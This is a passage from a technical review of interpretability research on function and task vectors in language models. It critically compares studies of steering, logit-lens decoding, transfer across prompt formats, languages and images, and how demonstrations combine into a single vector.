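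Todd and colleagues also got mixed results when they decoded function vectors. The plural vector decoded to plural nouns, the past-tense vector to past-tense verbs and the capitals vector to capital cities. The antonym vector decoded to words about opposition or reversal, such as "counterpart" and "negate". The English-to-French vector decoded to nonsense, even though it made the model translate.

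They then tested whether the words account for the vector's effect. Let D(v) be the distribution over words that vector v decodes to, and let Q(k) be the same distribution restricted to its k most likely words. They searched for a new vector v̂ that decodes to those words with the same relative probabilities:

v̂ = argmin over u of CE(Q(k), D(u)),

where CE is cross-entropy, a measure of the mismatch between two distributions. If the top words were what mattered, the new vector should have worked as well as the original. The table gives zero-shot accuracy.

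| Task | Original vector | Rebuilt from top 100 words | Rebuilt from all 50,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 48.2% | 4.8% | 39.6% |
| Capitalise | 70.5% | 5.7% | 51.5% |
| Country to capital | 83.2% | 58.1% | 29.0% |
| English to French | 44.7% | 4.8% | 42.0% |
| Present to past | 19.7% | 4.4% | 6.8% |
| Singular to plural | 47.0% | 23.3% | 27.4% |

The rebuilt vectors matched the target words very closely, so a poor fit does not explain the low scores in the middle column. For most tasks, the top 100 words leave out nearly everything that makes the vector work. The capitals task is the exception, perhaps because making the model more likely to name a city helps it produce the right one.

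Matching the probabilities of the whole vocabulary recovers much more for antonyms and French. This may simply be because 50,000 probabilities constrain a vector of a few thousand numbers so tightly that the search largely recovers the original vector. Whether the words look sensible is therefore weak evidence of whether a vector works.

### Steering towards an answer that no lens can read

*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) extended this comparison to 12 tasks and six models, the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B-v0.3. Steering often succeeded where the logit lens could not find the answer, although Nadaf had expected it to fail there.

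Nadaf's vectors are differences between two averages,

v = mean(h with demonstrations) − mean(h zero-shot),

where h is the hidden state at the last token and each average covers the same 15 inputs. Nadaf calls them function vectors, although the method does not select any heads. Steering adds αv to a zero-shot prompt, and the reported accuracy is the best over all layers and over strengths α from 0.5 to 5, which favours the vectors somewhat.

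Each task has eight templates, such as "The opposite of {X} is", "antonym({X}) =" and "What is the antonym of {X}?". Extracting a vector with one template and testing it on another gives 56 directed pairs per task, or 4,032 over all tasks and models. Most vectors worked almost as well on a different template. In the base version of Llama, average accuracy on antonyms was 74% whether the template was the same or different, while accuracy fell from 89% to 79% on past tenses and from 83% to 66% on Spanish translation.

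Vectors transferred no worse between styles of template, for example from a question to a formula, than within a style. Transfer depended much more on the vector's accuracy in its own template (r between 0.80 and 0.93). For antonyms in the same model, that accuracy ranged from 10% to 92% across the eight templates.

The cosine similarity between two templates' vectors was almost useless for predicting transfer. Once the task was known, it explained at most another 1.1% of the variance. Judging vectors by how similar they look can therefore be misleading.

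Nadaf takes the template results as evidence that the vectors carry an abstract instruction independent of style. But every template names or describes the task. A prompt that reads "The opposite of hot is" already specifies an antonym, so the vector doesn't have to. Opiełka and colleagues found nearly orthogonal vectors for open-ended and multiple-choice questions, which differ from each other more than Nadaf's templates do.

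The vector may partly add a tendency to answer immediately in one word, as the demonstrations do. The base version of Mistral gave the right antonym on 2% of zero-shot prompts without the vector and 74% with it. Failure to identify the task seems unlikely to explain all the errors it made without the vector. Steering also worked best on the tasks that each model already did best zero-shot, with correlations from 0.72 to 0.87. Adding a synonym vector to a prompt that asks for an antonym could help show whether the vector supplies the task or the answer format. If the model then gives more correct antonyms, the vector is supplying something other than the task.

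To compare steering with the logit lens, Nadaf counted a task as steerable in a given model if average accuracy with steering exceeded 10%, and as decodable if the correct answer's first token was among the lens's top ten more than 10% of the time at some layer. Of the 72 combinations of task and model, 58 were both, ten were only steerable, three were only decodable, and one was neither. The ten included naming capitals in the base version of Llama. Steering at layer 4 reached 88% accuracy on the best template, but the right capital was in the lens's top ten at most 5.6% of the time at any layer.

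This gap is less surprising because Nadaf applied the logit lens to runs without the vector and looked for the answer, not the task. At the last layer, the lens gives the model's own prediction. Without the vector, this model named the right capital on only 8% of prompts, so finding few correct capitals with the lens mostly reflects that low accuracy.

The scoring also differs. Steering counts as correct if the answer appears anywhere in the next few tokens, while the lens is scored only on the first token. When the task is to name a word's first letter, the expected answer is a single character, which could appear by chance inside an unrelated word. That task produced the largest gap in the study, 96% for steering and 4.7% for the lens in the instruction-tuned Llama.

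Nadaf tried two stronger decoders. One of them, the *tuned lens*, corrects each layer's state before decoding it. Nadaf's version rescales and shifts each entry to make the state resemble the final layer's. It closed one of the gaps, of which Nadaf counts 14 for this test rather than ten. But even a perfect correction would not reveal the answer if the final state doesn't contain it.

The other decoder was a small neural network trained to predict the answer from unsteered states, with a control network trained on shuffled answers. The decoder found the answer in five of the ten cases. In the instruction-tuned Gemma, it identified first letters 91% of the time, compared with 35% for the control and 8% for the logit lens. For the colours of objects, it scored above 80% in all six models, but Nadaf rightly disregarded those scores because the control also scored above 80%, as there are few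 colours to choose from.

The lens is more informative when applied to steered runs. In the instruction-tuned Mistral, adding the vector for object colours raised the lens's success rate from 1.2% to 91.8%. In the base version of Llama, the lens's success rate for capitals stayed below 8% at every layer, although steering succeeded. Nadaf suggests that vectors write the answer into states the lens can read in Mistral models, but redirect computation in Llama models.

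When the next token in a steered run is the answer, I expect the lens to find it at the last layer. If Nadaf's readings of steered runs include that layer, as those of unsteered runs do, then Llama often wrote something else before the answer, and much of the apparent difference between model families may come from scoring.

The study shows that a vector can lead a model to answers it was not already about to give. This fits the idea that the vector triggers a computation in later layers, but the study does not show whether demonstrations trigger that computation in the same way.

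### Does the vector recreate a natural state?

Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, begin with a case where it is easy to tell whether the model uses a representation. They trained 7-billion-parameter models to follow a series of moves and write down the resulting state after each one. The state includes one bit that depends on the order of the moves. They changed the model's internal representation of that bit at one written state without changing the text.

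If the model uses this representation, it should apply the next move to the altered state. It did so 80% of the time under one set of rules and 91% under another, compared with about 2% after random edits of the same kind. When the researchers kept the edit but changed the next move, the model's next state tended to change with it. An edit that only promoted one answer could not have produced this pattern.

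A function vector built for the first set of rules led to the intended next state on 64% of new examples, which seems similar to the success of the edits made within a small subspace. However, at most about 13% of the vector's squared length lay in that subspace. Two interventions can therefore produce much the same behaviour through quite different internal changes.

Ordinary word tasks have no known rule for updating a hidden state, so Shih and colleagues asked the weaker question of whether an effective function vector reproduces the state that correct demonstrations create at the same token and layer. They tested past tenses in Qwen2.5-7B and English-to-Spanish translation in Llama-3.1-8B, with 64 new prompts for each. Each test started from a prompt with shuffled labels, and a matching prompt with correct labels supplied the natural state for comparison.

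For each intervention c, they measured the average rise Δ(c) in the log-probability of the right answer relative to a fixed wrong one. They divided it by the average gain G from a reference intervention, which replaces the last token's state with the natural one at the chosen layer and every later layer:

E(c) = mean Δ(c) / mean G.

A score of 1 matches the reference, 0 means no effect, and a negative score means movement towards the wrong answer.

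| Intervention on the last token | Qwen, past tense | Llama, Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Natural state at all later layers (reference) | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Natural state at one layer | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Function vector at the strength chosen for steering | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Function vector scaled down to the natural change | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Natural change scaled up to the function vector's length | 0.612 | −0.101 |
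| Average natural change from other prompts, same length | 0.613 | 0.085 |
| Another task's function vector, same length | 0.665 | −0.028 |
| Random direction, same length | 0.175 | −0.316 |

The effective vectors were 77 times as long as the typical difference between the correct-label and shuffled-label states in Qwen, and 26 times as long in Llama. When scaled down to the length of that difference, they had almost no effect. So in these two settings, the vectors did not work by restoring the state that demonstrations normally produce at that layer.

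The choice of layer probably explains why patching in the natural state at one layer failed for Shih and colleagues but worked for Hendel and colleagues. Hendel and colleagues searched for the layer where patching worked best, while Shih and colleagues chose layer 7 in Qwen and layer 8 in Llama because steering worked well there. The heads that make up Shih and colleagues' function vectors all sit in later layers, so the natural state at the patched layer could not contain those heads' contribution. This may also be why the natural difference was so small and the ratios of 77 and 26 so large.

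The rows with equal lengths test whether the direction matters. In Llama it did, since only the Spanish vector clearly helped. In Qwen, a vector for a different task helped at least as much as the past-tense vector, and so did both versions of the natural change. Random directions had a smaller effect, so length alone was not enough. But the result is not evidence that the past-tense vector specifically encodes the past tense.

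Qwen's wrong answers were past-tense forms of other verbs, so a large push that stopped the model from imitating the mismatched demonstrations might have raised the score without conveying anything about tense. The study covers one task and one layer in each model, so the contrast may come from the tasks rather than from a general difference between Qwen and Llama.

Shih and colleagues also tested whether the vector's effect follows the meaning of the answer. They kept the underlying task the same, assigned the correct answer to one of two arbitrary labels, and then swapped the assignment. Without steering, Qwen followed the assignment on 93% of pairs and Llama on 70%.

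Let g₀ be the vector's effect on the preference for label 0 over label 1 when label 0 is correct, and g₁ the same effect when label 1 is correct. A vector that promotes the correct answer should make g₀ positive and g₁ negative. The researchers therefore split the effect into

S = (g₀ − g₁)/2 and T = (g₀ + g₁)/2,

where S follows the meaning and T stays with the literal label. S was negative in both models, at −0.32 in Qwen and −0.25 in Llama, so on average the vectors pushed slightly against the correct assignment. T was −1.09 in Qwen, which means that the vectors favoured label 1 whether or not it was correct.

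The unsteered models could adapt to the new assignment, but the vectors' effect did not reverse with it. This rules out the simple account that the vector marks whichever answer is correct. The result is weaker evidence against the vector encoding a task such as translation, because choosing between labels differs in format from writing the translated word.

In a further test, the researchers added the vector at its usual layer and subtracted it at a later one. If the layers in between had used the vector to set up a lasting task representation, its effect should have survived the subtraction. For all 14 vectors they tested, the task-specific effect disappeared unless they subtracted the vector late in the network, at layers 22 to 24 in Qwen and 18 to 25 in Llama. The vector apparently has to remain present for most of the computation, unlike a reference that is no longer needed once it has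 triggered a procedure.

These experiments make it hard to infer from steering alone that the model relies on the vector. They cast less doubt on the conflicting-task test, because that test inserted a state at the size the model had produced and kept the demonstrations in the prompt. But the test covered only three pairs of tasks, and it replaced one task's state with another's rather than removing only the task information.

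### Controls for a convincing test

None of the experiments described so far includes all of these controls:

1. Run the test with demonstrations in the prompt as well as zero-shot. The important comparison is between ordinary few-shot accuracy and accuracy after removing the vector's contribution. Replacing that contribution with its average over many tasks disturbs the model less than setting it to zero, and accuracy on unrelated tasks shows whether the removal did general damage.

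2. If removing the vector at one token or layer has no effect, remove it from several together before concluding that the model doesn't use it. Include the last token before the answer, and choose the layer for the intervention being tested, because the best layer for steering may be a poor one for patching.

3. Compare the vector with others of the same length. Another task's vector is a harder test than a random direction, as the Qwen results show.

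4. Report the vector's length relative to the change that demonstrations make at that layer, and include a run at the natural size.

5. Use at least some prompts that do not name the task. Where the prompt does name it, add the wrong task's vector and check that accuracy does not rise.

6. Change something that should alter the answer, such as the query or the assignment of labels, and predict the new answer in advance. The vector's effect should follow the change.

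7. Give every probe a control trained on shuffled answers, and score decoding and steering by the same rule. If steering may take five tokens to reach the answer, a lens that checks only the first token is not a fair comparison.

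## Changing the format, wording, language or modality

Researchers have two ways to test whether an extracted vector depends on the form of the prompt. They can take a vector from one kind of prompt and insert it into another, which tests whether the vector is *portable*. Or they can extract a second vector from the other kind of prompt and compare the two, which tests whether the encoding is *invariant*. A vector can be portable even if the encoding isn't invariant, because the later layers may respond in much the same way to two quite different vectors. Several studies that seem to contradict each other tested different properties.

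### New templates and ordinary sentences

Todd and colleagues extracted vectors from GPT-J using prompts that mark inputs with "Q:" and outputs with "A:", then inserted them into prompts built from 20 other templates with different prefixes and separators. Averaged over six tasks, zero-shot accuracy in the new templates was 40.0% with the vector and 6.2% without it, compared with 57.5% with the vector in the original template. The spread was wide, at 16.7 percentage points either side of the 40.0% average. On prompts with shuffled labels, accuracy was 76.2% with the vector and 32.3% without it, both somewhat lower than in the original template.

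An ordinary sentence resembles the demonstrations even less than a new template does. Todd and colleagues placed a word x in each of five sentences and added the antonym vector to GPT-J at the last token and at every token it then generated. They counted the answer as correct if the antonym appeared within five tokens.

| Sentence | Without vector | With antonym vector |
|---|---|---|
| The word "x", means | 1.5% | 55.2% |
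| When I think of the word "x", it usually means | 0.3% | 67.7% |
| When I think of x, I usually | 0.0% | 61.1% |
| A longer text about looking x up in a dictionary | 2.7% | 46.0% |
| The word x can be understood as a synonym for | 2.4% | 52.7% |

The last sentence gives the strongest evidence, because GPT-J produced an antonym for about half of the words even though the sentence called for a synonym. The vector must therefore supply the task and not just a tendency to answer in one word. Nadaf's vectors also worked across templates, but every template named the task, so that experiment could not distinguish between the two explanations.

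The scoring is more lenient here than in the template test, because the antonym may appear at any of five tokens and the vector acts on each of them. With the English-to-French vector, GPT-J completed a sentence about synonyms for "link" with "lien", then repeated the whole sentence in French. Todd and colleagues infer that the vector had captured more than the one-word translations in the demonstrations. They may be right, but inserting the vector at every new token would tend to keep the model writing French anyway, which may explain the result.

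All of these vectors came from one template, so the experiments show that the vectors are fairly portable, but they don't show what a vector from another format would look like.

### Extracting the vector from several formats

Opiełka and colleagues tested invariance directly, using seven concepts: antonyms, synonyms, translation, past tenses, plurals, categories (apple → fruit) and causes (rain → wet). They presented each concept in three formats: open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions in French or Spanish, and multiple-choice questions in English, where the model answers with the letter of an option. They ran 50 prompts for each combination of concept and format, 1,050 in total, through Llama 3.1 at 8 and 70 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 at 7 and 72 billion.

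They then ranked the attention heads by two different criteria. The causal ranking is the one Todd and colleagues used, by how far a head restores the correct answer in corrupted prompts, except that it averages over all three formats. Adding up the outputs of the top-ranked heads gives a function vector. The other ranking uses *representational similarity analysis*, a method from neuroscience that does not intervene on the model:

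1. Record the head's output at the last token of every prompt.
2. Compute the cosine similarity between the outputs for each pair of prompts. It is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are orthogonal.
3. Label each pair 1 if both prompts illustrate the same concept, whatever their formats, and 0 otherwise.
4. Compute the rank correlation between the similarities and the labels.

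A head scores highly if its outputs for antonym prompts resemble each other across all three formats and differ from its outputs for other concepts. Opiełka and colleagues add up the outputs of the highest-scoring heads and call the sum a *concept vector*.

Function vectors grouped by question format. In Llama 3.1 70B, vectors from the same type of question had an average cosine similarity of 0.90 across different concepts. Two vectors for the same concept were nearly orthogonal when one came from open-ended questions and the other from multiple choice. The grouping persisted when the researchers rewrote the multiple-choice prompts so that the model had to answer with the chosen word instead of its letter, so the difference between word and letter answers can't be the only cause.

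Concept vectors grouped mainly by concept, though format still had some effect. The grouping by concept is partly a result of the method, which selects heads for that property.

The top heads in the two rankings were mostly different. Among the top 20, the rankings shared one head in Llama 3.1 8B, none in the 70B model, four in Qwen 2.5 7B and one in the 72B model. The overlap was larger further down the rankings. In Llama 3.1 8B, 28 of the top 100 heads appeared in both, whereas two random selections of 100 would share about ten.

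### What each vector does to "salty"

Opiełka and colleagues compared the vectors' effects using prompts that mix examples of two tasks. In one prompt, examples of English antonyms alternate with translations into French, and the query is "salty". Without steering, Llama 3.1 70B assigns 49% probability to "sa", the start of a French translation, and 2% to "sweet". The table lists the tokens whose probability rose most, in percentage points, when the researchers added an antonym vector.

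| Source of the antonym vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended, English | "sweet" +56 | "sweet" +49 |
| Open-ended, French | "su" +31, "dou" +27 | "sweet" +54 |
| Multiple choice, English | opening bracket +53 | "sweet" +35 |

"Su" and "dou" are probably the beginnings of "sucré" and "doux", French words for "sweet". The function vector from French prompts therefore encoded the antonym task and also favoured French. Vectors from Spanish prompts raised the probability of French words almost as much, so it seems that they carry a general signal for a foreign language and that the French examples in the prompt determine which one. The function vector from multiple-choice prompts mostly promoted the bracket that precedes an answer letter, and no antonym was among the five tokens that gained most.

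Over 100 prompts per concept, function vectors generally produced larger gains than concept vectors when they came from open-ended English prompts, the format used in the test, but their effect often fell when they came from another format, especially multiple choice. Concept vectors had smaller but steadier effects. In another test, the prompts mixed Spanish antonyms with translations from Spanish into English. Concept vectors from English antonym prompts strengthened the antonym concept while the prompt determined the language, so the model gave Spanish antonyms, such as "muerto" (dead) for "vivo" (alive).

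But concept vectors had almost no effect on zero-shot prompts. The mixed prompts already contain examples of the concept, so a concept vector only has to strengthen one of the two tasks present. Function vectors can make the model perform a task without any examples, but in this study they depended more on format than concept vectors did.

### Different directions with similar effects

Opiełka and colleagues also found that head outputs from one format can work in another, even though the vectors for different formats are nearly orthogonal. In Llama 3.1 70B, they took a head's average output from multiple-choice prompts and patched it into corrupted open-ended prompts in English. The most effective head raised the probability of the correct answer by 23 percentage points. The largest rise was 41 points when patching from French to English and 22 points from English to French.

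Patching from either open-ended format into multiple choice had almost no effect, with rises of at most 2 points. This may be because the model has to match its answer to a letter, and the open-ended prompts do not convey this requirement. Most of the evidence for effects across formats therefore comes from patches into open-ended prompts.

A toy example shows how such effects fit with near-orthogonality. Suppose a vector has four entries, which stand for "antonym", "plural", "open-ended" and "multiple choice", and that the format entries are three times as large as the concept entries:

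- antonym, open-ended: (1, 0, 3, 0)
- plural, open-ended: (0, 1, 3, 0)
- antonym, multiple choice: (1, 0, 0, 3)

Each vector has length √10. The two open-ended vectors have a cosine similarity of 9/10, although their concepts differ. The two antonym vectors have a similarity of only 1/10, although their concept entries are identical. A later layer that reads only the first entry would respond to both antonym vectors the same way.

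These figures resemble the measured ones, so the results for whole vectors do not rule out a shared concept component. Opiełka and colleagues argue that near-orthogonality means any abstract concept is not linearly accessible in a format-independent form. The toy vectors are a counterexample, because reading a single entry is a linear operation. Cosine similarity mostly reflects whatever makes up the bulk of a vector, which here appears to be the format.

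Alternatively, later layers could respond to "antonym in an open-ended question" and "antonym in multiple choice" in separate ways that lead to the same computation. The function vectors would then have similar effects but no common part. Patching across formats can't distinguish this from the toy example, because the patch would work in both cases.

If the vectors for different formats share a concept component, the model has a single encoding of "antonym", mixed with information about format. If they do not, it has several encodings with the same effect, and "the antonym vector" refers to a family of vectors. Subtracting each format's average vector over all concepts and comparing the remainders would help decide which is true. In the toy example, the remainders for "antonym" would match.

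### Demonstrations and instructions

A prompt can also specify a task by describing it. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, extracted function vectors from instructions such as "Map country names to their capitals", covering 12 models and 50 tasks. Llama-3.1-405B, a much larger model, wrote the instructions from examples of each task, and they kept the five that worked best for each smaller model and task.

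The causal method of extraction requires uninformative prompts, but an instruction has no labels to shuffle. So Davidson and colleagues replaced the instruction with a string of unrelated tokens, a piece of Wikipedia text or an instruction for a different task, each about as long and as probable as the original. They then selected the 20 heads with the largest average effect.

The resulting vectors raised zero-shot accuracy from below 20% to above 50% in the best models. They worked much better in instruction-tuned models than in base models.

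Demonstrations and instructions gave similar accuracy, but their top-ranked heads mostly differed. Without any intervention, the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B averaged 85% with either kind of prompt, yet only four heads were in its top 20 for both. For the two Llama-3.2-3B models, the number was seven. Two random sets of 20 would share fewer than one head on average, so the overlap is small but above chance. *The Geometry of Prompting* likewise concludes that prompting methods with similar performance adapt a model to a task through different mechanisms.

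The two searches may have found different heads partly because they used different uninformative prompts. Demonstrations with shuffled labels still show what the answers look like, while a piece of Wikipedia text does not. The search on instructions could therefore favour heads that convey the kind of answer, which the search on demonstrations would be less likely to find.

Davidson and colleagues next added both vectors at the same layer. In three of the four models they examined most closely, this gave higher accuracy than either vector alone, which suggests that the vectors carry complementary information. But adding the same vector twice worked about as well for some models and tests, so part of the gain came from adding a larger vector.

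The researchers also built mixed vectors by taking the heads chosen for one kind of prompt and using their outputs on the other kind. Every mixed vector performed worse than an unmixed one. Heads chosen for instructions usually worked better with outputs from demonstrations than heads chosen for demonstrations did with outputs from instructions, so the researchers infer that learning from demonstrations is the more basic ability.

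The causal scores support that inference less than they seem to. Across the four models, the instruction heads had an average effect of about 0.003 to 0.004 on demonstration prompts, and the demonstration heads had an average effect of about 0.001 to 0.003 on instruction prompts. But the best heads generally have larger effects on demonstration prompts. In relative terms, the demonstration heads transferred better, achieving 28 to 50% of the instruction heads' effect on instruction prompts, while the instruction heads achieved 16 to 25% of the demonstration heads' effect on demonstration prompts.

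In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (April 2026), Yang, Li and colleagues looked for heads that the two kinds of prompt have in common. They passed each head's output through the logit lens and looked for words that describe the task. They call a head a *lexical task head* if at least one of its top ten tokens is on a list of such words for at least 10% of the prompts of one style.

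One head in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct decodes to "cities" for the prompt "The capital city of Japan is", where the word could come from the prompt's wording. The head also decodes to "cities" for a prompt that only lists countries with their capitals and does not contain the word. For prompts about which company makes a product, it decodes to "companies". Averaged over 17 tasks, 73% of a task's lexical heads appeared with both instructions and demonstrations.

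The researchers then multiplied these heads' average outputs by a scaling factor and patched them into prompts such as "Japan:", which don't specify a task. This recovered between 10% and 90% of performance, depending on the task, and outputs from instructions and demonstrations had similar effects. Outputs from a related task, such as naming a country's currency, did not have this effect. So unlike the concept vectors of Opiełka and colleagues, these heads' outputs can make the model perform a task without other cues, though for some tasks they recover little of the performance.

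Lexical heads may also help explain why wording matters so much. In Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy on the same antonym queries varied up to fourfold between prompts. Prompts that produced correct answers activated more lexical heads, and more strongly. Ambiguous demonstrations had the opposite effect. After the pair "Hwasong-6: North Korea", which could show a product's maker or its country, the model answered "America" for the Bluesmobile instead of "Dodge".

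The 73% that Yang and colleagues found doesn't contradict the small overlap that Davidson and colleagues found, because the two studies selected heads differently. Yang and colleagues selected lexical task heads, which they treat as distinct from function-vector heads, by what the heads represent, and found much in common between prompt styles. Davidson and colleagues selected the heads with the largest causal effects and found mostly separate sets. The 73% also depends on a lenient threshold and on word lists that the researchers chose, although lists written by other language models identified comparable heads.

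### Other languages

If a vector from English-to-French examples encodes translation in general, it should also help with other target languages. Laiyk, Gallego and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Language-Agnosticity in Function Vectors*, tested this in three models with 2 to 3 billion parameters: Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-3B and Tiny Aya. They extracted vectors for translation from English into French, German and Spanish, and evaluated each on 120 English words with translations in ten languages. They scaled the vector v to the length of the hidden state h:

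h′ = h + α‖h‖ · v/‖v‖.

For each word and language, they ranked all possible next tokens from most to least likely and found the rank of the correct translation's first token. They measured success as that token's rank without the vector minus its rank with the vector.

The correct token rose in rank on average in all ten languages, including four that no vector had been extracted from (Arabic, Hindi, Japanese and Chinese). The tokens that gained most were often translations of the query, which suggests that the vectors did more than favour foreign words in general. For the query "wallet", one vector raised the words for it in several languages at once. The translation directions compared all shared six to eight of their top ten heads, depending on the model.

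Removing the vector's direction from the residual stream lowered the rank of correct translations across languages but changed accuracy on general benchmarks by at most one or two points. The direction therefore seems to matter specifically for translation.

Laiyk and colleagues point out that a token's rank can improve greatly, for example from 10,000th to 5,000th place, without the model producing that token. The zero-shot prompts also named no target language, so a vector that conveyed "translate" without "into French" could raise the ranks of both a Spanish and a Japanese word. Such vectors must convey more than that, because the English-to-French vector from Todd and colleagues made GPT-J produce the French word for nearly half of the queries. A translation vector seems to contain a signal for translation in general and a weaker or separate one for the target language.

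In *Cross-lingual Functional Vectors for Emotion Detection in Large Language Models*, Xue, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) measured task performance instead of rank. The task was to identify emotions, such as joy or fear, in English, German, Chinese, Spanish and Russian sentences. They extracted a vector from five demonstrations in one language and added it to zero-shot prompts in another.

In Qwen3-8B, a vector's source language hardly affected how much it improved emotion classification. On English sentences, macro-F1 (which weights every emotion equally and has a maximum of 100) rose from 36.4 without a vector to 53.7 with the English vector. Vectors from the other four languages gave 50.5 to 54.4, and the Spanish vector did slightly better than the English one. On German sentences, the score rose from 16.9 to 41.9 with the German vector and to 44.1 with the English one.

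These prompts already contained the instructions and the list of emotions, so the vector did not have to specify the task. It might have helped the model begin its answer with a label, which matters because Xue and colleagues scored only the first generated token. They also tried prompts that added colours and nationalities to the list of possible labels. With these prompts, Qwen's score on English fell to 0.6 without a vector but was 48.6 with the English vector. The vector clearly directed the model towards emotion labels. It is harder to tell how much it helped the model recognise emotions, because a model that could already recognise them would score much higher once it stopped answering with colours or nationalities.

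### Images

A vision-language model accepts images as well as text. In *Vision-Language Models Create Cross-Modal Task Representations*, Luo, Darrell and Bar (2024) tested whether a task vector from text examples would work on an image. In one task, the text examples pair countries with their capitals, and the query is a picture that stands for a country. The researchers saved the hidden state at the last separator in the text prompt and patched it into a run that contained only the image.

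The six tasks include giving the scientific names of animals and the colours of foods. The table compares this vector with ordinary prompting and with image examples, using five examples in each case. Always giving the most common answer in the examples would score 0.14.

| Model | Text examples in prompt | Vector from text examples | Image examples in prompt | Vector from image examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
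| LLaVA-v1.5 | 0.18 | 0.32 | – | – |
| Mantis-Fuyu | 0.09 | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Idefics2 | 0.18 | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.31 |

On average, the vector from text examples did better than every alternative, including putting the full text examples in the prompt. With the full examples, the models tended to describe the image or repeat the input. This is good evidence that the vector transfers from text to images, but it also means that the models respond to a vector for a task they fail to apply to images by themselves.

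The vector failed on some tasks, which the averages don't show. In LLaVA, it scored 0.18 for the names of young animals and 0.31 for the flavours of foods, the same as always giving the most common answer. On capitals, where that strategy scores zero, the vector scored 0.31.

Luo and colleagues conclude that the task representation is invariant to both modality and format, which seems to conflict with the near-orthogonal vectors that Opiełka and colleagues found. Some of Luo and colleagues' evidence comes from the representations themselves. In Idefics2, vectors from text and image examples grouped mainly by task in a two-dimensional plot, and the logit lens gave "headquarters" as the top word for capitals in both cases. But vectors can group by task without being identical, and only the inputs became images, while the answers remained the same written words. Cheng and Zhang could often switch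 a model from writing a word twice to uppercasing it by replacing only the demonstrated outputs. If the outputs carry much of the information about the task, text and image examples with the same answers should produce similar vectors.

The study also tested vectors from instructions. In Idefics2, a vector from a single instruction worked about as well as one from five text examples, and averaging the two improved on the examples alone by 18%. This is better evidence that instructions and examples provide complementary information than the sum of two vectors in the study by Davidson and colleagues. An average cannot be longer than the longer of the two vectors, so the improvement is less likely to come from a larger vector.

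### How abstract the vectors are

Vectors tended to keep their effect when the form of the answer stayed the same. New separators, sentences in another language and images in place of words changed how the task or query appeared, but not the kind of answer required. Function vectors transferred poorly between open-ended and multiple-choice questions, where the answer changed from a word to a letter. Transfer was partial when the language of the answer changed, since the function vector from French prompts still made the model produce antonyms, but in French.

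The template and image tests therefore support only limited abstraction. A vector can leave out the particular words, separators and even modality of the examples but still encode the answer's format. Opiełka and colleagues suggest treating a function vector as specific to both a task and a format, so that the model has one vector for "antonym in multiple choice" and another for "antonym in an open-ended question".

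The shared heads are weaker evidence of abstraction than they might appear, because a head can appear in two rankings and write different things in each format. Opiełka and colleagues found three heads in Llama 3.1 70B that were among the ten most important in all three formats, but the outputs of these heads for the same concept were nearly orthogonal between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts. The lexical heads provide better evidence, because Yang and colleagues also compared the words these heads decode to and the effects of patching them. But all the prompts in that comparison called for an open-ended answer, so we do not know whether the same heads would still decode to "opposite" in a multiple-choice question about antonyms.

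## Finding the tasks that one vector cannot carry

Most tasks in the experiments so far apply one simple rule to one word, such as translating it or giving its antonym. Success on these tasks doesn't show that every kind of task has a vector. How a model combines its demonstrations suggests where to look for exceptions, because a vector can't supply information lost in that step.

### How demonstrations add up

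Wang and colleagues split a prompt's function vector into one part for each demonstration. To get the part v(i), they blocked the final token's attention to everything except demonstration i and the query, then added up the outputs of the function-vector heads as usual. They also ran the prompt without blocking and tried to rebuild its full vector as a weighted sum:

v ≈ w(1)v(1) + w(2)v(2) + … + w(n)v(n).

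The weights were fitted by least squares to a whole batch of prompts, so each weight belongs to a position in the prompt, not to a particular word pair. In Gemma-2-2B, the rebuilt vectors had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.925 with the originals and accounted for at least 87.5% of their variance. In zero-shot runs, the rebuilt vectors achieved most of the accuracy of the originals.

Some of this fit follows from the architecture, because an attention head's output is a weighted sum of what it copies from each earlier token, so contributions from separate demonstrations add up within the head. The more informative result is that one fixed weight per position works across many prompts.

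The weights shift when some demonstrations are ambiguous, as with "put → put", which fits both the past tense and plain copying. In one test on past tenses, only three of the ten demonstrations identified the task. Those three received 32% of the function-vector heads' attention, about an equal share, when the demonstrations could not attend to each other, and 61% when they could. Letting the demonstrations attend to each other improved the vectors mainly by changing where the heads attended, and less consistently by changing what they copied.

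### One condensed demonstration

Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, propose that an inserted task vector acts like a single demonstration formed from a weighted sum of the original demonstrations. Dong and colleagues (2026) call this the "Task Vectors as Representative Demonstrations" conjecture, and it predicts that a single task vector will fail on some tasks.

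The argument starts from a linear transformer, a simplified model whose attention layers lack the usual nonlinear steps. The model sees demonstrations (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ) that follow a rule y = Wx, where W is a new random matrix for each prompt, and it has to apply the same rule to a query. Earlier work had found that the best single layer estimates W, up to a constant, as

Ŵ = y₁x₁ᵀ + … + yₙxₙᵀ.

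Each term is a matrix that stores one input together with its output. Dong and colleagues then added a blank token to each demonstration to stand for the arrow. They show that training can converge to a solution in which the first layer writes two sums at the arrow, x̄ = Σβᵢxᵢ for the inputs and ȳ = Σβᵢyᵢ for the outputs. The weights of the models they trained closely matched this solution.

If an experimenter inserts this arrow's state into a prompt without demonstrations, the model can use only the pair (x̄, ȳ). Its estimate becomes Ŵ = ȳx̄ᵀ, which has rank one, so every query produces a multiple of the same vector ȳ.

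Two dimensions are enough to show the problem. Let e₁ = (1, 0) and e₂ = (0, 1), and let the task be to swap them. The demonstration e₁ → e₂ gives the matrix e₂e₁ᵀ, whose rows are (0, 0) and (1, 0). It maps e₁ to e₂ but sends e₂ to zero. The demonstration e₂ → e₁ adds e₁e₂ᵀ, and the sum, whose rows are (0, 1) and (1, 0), swaps the two vectors. A model given both demonstrations can therefore do the task.

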